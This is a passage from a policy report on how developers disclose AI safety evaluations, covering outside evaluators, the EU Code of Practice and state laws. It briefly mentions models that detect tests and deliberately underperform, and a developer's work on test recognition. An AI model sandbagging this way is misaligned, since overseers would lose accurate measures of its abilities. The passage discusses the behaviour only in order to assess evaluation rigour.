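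Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its higher risk threshold for biology. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that the company hasn't made clear what results would have led to the opposite decision, which STREAM asks developers to state. A reader can't tell whether crossing the threshold would have taken a feasibility score of 4 or 8. Mowshowitz also doubts that this kind of exercise would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

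### What an outside evaluator can report

The same model report contains a summary by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR (2026) also published the summary, with an unusually clear note on its independence. Anthropic did not pay for the evaluation. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

METR also discloses that its observations date from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before publication, and that it relied on access through the model's API and some information from Anthropic. It thought the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It also thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, though it was uncertain. METR refers readers to a later assessment for which it had much more inside information.

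These details let a reader judge how much weight to give the summary. It is an outsider's early opinion, based on limited information and worded in a way both sides accepted. The note doesn't show what Anthropic changed, if anything. Both sides could easily clear this up by publishing the first draft next to the final one, with any dangerous details removed.

Outside evaluators often work with restricted access, little technical information and short deadlines. If they find nothing alarming, there may have been nothing to find, or they may not have had the time or access to find it. If a model report includes only the statement that "external experts tested the model", readers can't tell which is true.

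### Why limits go unreported

People who leave out a limit rarely face consequences. Suppose two companies sell triage systems with the same accuracy. One publishes the number of emergencies its system missed, and the other advertises "expert-level performance". A buyer comparing their brochures will probably prefer the second product, and the first company will be under pressure to write a vaguer brochure next year. Disclosure is much easier for a company when its competitors have to disclose the same things.

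Disclosing problems also gives critics something to quote. Anthropic published how common its model's suspicions were, which led critics to fault it for not measuring their effect. A developer that never measured how common they were would have avoided this criticism. Readers who want more disclosure should therefore be careful not to assume that the company that discloses the most problems has the most.

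Developers also sometimes release models before publishing a safety report, or without publishing one at all. In April 2025, *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*, an article on the news site TechCrunch, reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Google said the release was experimental, and it published a card later that month. *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, also from TechCrunch, reported that OpenAI gave a different reason for not publishing a report, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Both reasons have some merit, since a full report on every minor update would waste effort. But people were already using both models, and whether the developer calls a model experimental makes little difference to a doctor asking it about a drug dose.

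Paperwork is a more ordinary obstacle. Reuel and colleagues note that reporting checklists demand a lot of attention and make different teams do the same work, and that people have not widely adopted such documentation in the past. Their tool therefore collects existing information instead of asking evaluators to fill in another form. But the three core items of VERSIO-AI can be reported in two sentences, so anyone who leaves them out is probably following habit or has never been asked for them.

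Developers also have good reasons to withhold some things. Published test questions can be hazardous or end up in training data, and a company's methods for getting the best performance from its model may be valuable to competitors. These reasons apply to the questions, the transcripts and perhaps the prompts, but not to how many biologists graded the answers, how often they disagreed, or what score would have worried the company.

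Finally, developers have usually faced no consequences for omitting an evaluation's limits. Readers can't object to the omission of a limit they don't know about, and the outsiders who might know about it depend on the developer for access to the next model. Legislators have recently begun to change this, mostly for the largest developers and the most extreme risks.

### The European Code of Practice

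The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them and reduce the risks. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out one way to do this. The Code is voluntary, as the Georgetown research centre CSET explains, and Meta declined to sign it. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act by some other method.

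According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce them a year later, including by demanding information or recalling a model.

Appendix 3 of the Code covers evaluations, which must have "high scientific and technical rigour". The Code's glossary divides this into three parts:

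| Requirement | Meaning | Examples of how to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The results are as accurate as possible under the test conditions | Large enough samples, repeated runs, keeping test questions out of training data, reporting how far human graders agree |
| External validity | The results are a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test | Documenting how the test differs from real conditions |
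| Reproducibility | Others can get consistent results with the same data and methods | Peer review, repetition by an independent party, giving data and code to the EU's AI Office |

This is close to what the researchers in earlier sections recommend, because documenting how a test differs from real conditions amounts to stating the test's limits. But the glossary gives such documentation only as an example, so a signatory could try to demonstrate external validity in another way.

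The Code also sets standards for eliciting a model's capabilities during evaluation. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, match the capabilities of potential misusers, and minimise deception by the model. The Code's definition of deception includes a model detecting a test and deliberately underperforming, so Anthropic's work on test recognition in Mythos 5.2 is directly relevant to whether its evaluations meet the standard.

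The Code goes further on domain experts than the American state laws described below. It requires teams that run evaluations to combine technical skill with knowledge of the relevant risk area, so a team running a biological test needs somebody who knows biology. It doesn't require this person to choose the metric or write the rubric. A company could probably comply by adding one biologist to a team of engineers who had already designed the test.

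Signatories must also use external evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions: the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or the company made reasonable efforts but could not find a qualified evaluator. The second is understandable, because few organisations can do this work, but it could also let a company avoid external evaluation by starting its search shortly before release.

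An evaluator counts as independent if it doesn't depend on the company financially, operationally or managerially, and the company doesn't control its conclusions. METR meets the financial condition because its work on Mythos 5.2 was unpaid. It is debatable whether the developer's right to edit the summary is compatible with the other conditions, although METR's approval of the final text makes the arrangement easier to defend.

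Much of the detail goes to the regulator. Signatories must keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after a model goes on sale, and give it to the AI Office on request. They also send the AI Office a full model report explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. The report must state the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would stop being valid, which is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring a statement of limits.

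Companies publish only a summary of the report for the public, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary needs to contain only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and companies can remove details to protect security or sensitive commercial information. A hospital may therefore never see the conditions that the AI Office sees. Withholding details that would help someone build a weapon makes sense, but it is harder to justify withholding the fact that a test covered only English or that the graders agreed on only 70% of the answers. The AI Office could reasonably press companies to include such facts in the summary.

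### Laws in California, New York and Illinois

The American federal guidance on benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, is voluntary, but three states have passed laws that bind large developers.

| Law | Binding from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
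| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 |

California's law deals most directly with evaluations. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require it to use outside evaluators, employ domain experts, or explain what its tests can't show. A developer could satisfy the rule on outside evaluators by stating "No third party took part", which would still tell readers something they would otherwise have to guess.

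The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This ban may matter more for the reporting of limits than the list of required contents does. A company that wrote "our tests show that the model cannot help novices make a pathogen", and left out that it had tested only multiple-choice questions, might have misled its readers even though each part of the sentence was defensible. But the rule exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a court would have to decide when an omission becomes misleading. A cautious company may find it safest to claim less, which would be an improvement.

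If a developer removes details for reasons such as trade secrecy or public safety, California requires it to describe what kind of information is missing and why, as far as those concerns allow. The developer must also keep the complete version for five years. Unlike STREAM, the law doesn't require an independent party to confirm that the removed details support the conclusion.

New York imposes similar duties. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A safety framework describes how a company intends to test its models. The company can promise excellent evaluations there without disclosing the results of a particular evaluation or which doctors or biologists helped design it.

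Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much the audits help with the problems in this report will depend on what the auditors examine and whom they hire. An accountant can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised to run, but deciding whether those tests measured the right thing takes somebody who knows the field. An audit team without a biologist could approve a biological evaluation that a biologist would quickly reject.

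All these rules concern severe or large-scale harm. California, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. A chatbot that repeatedly sends asthma patients home too early would not meet this definition, however many patients it harmed in total, and neither would an AI legal assistant that cites the wrong deadline or an AI tutor that teaches incorrect algebra. Other laws, such as those on medical devices or consumer protection, may apply to some of these products. Where they don't, a hospital, law firm or school has to ask the supplier who wrote the rubric and which cases the test left out, and is most likely to get an answer before it signs the contract.
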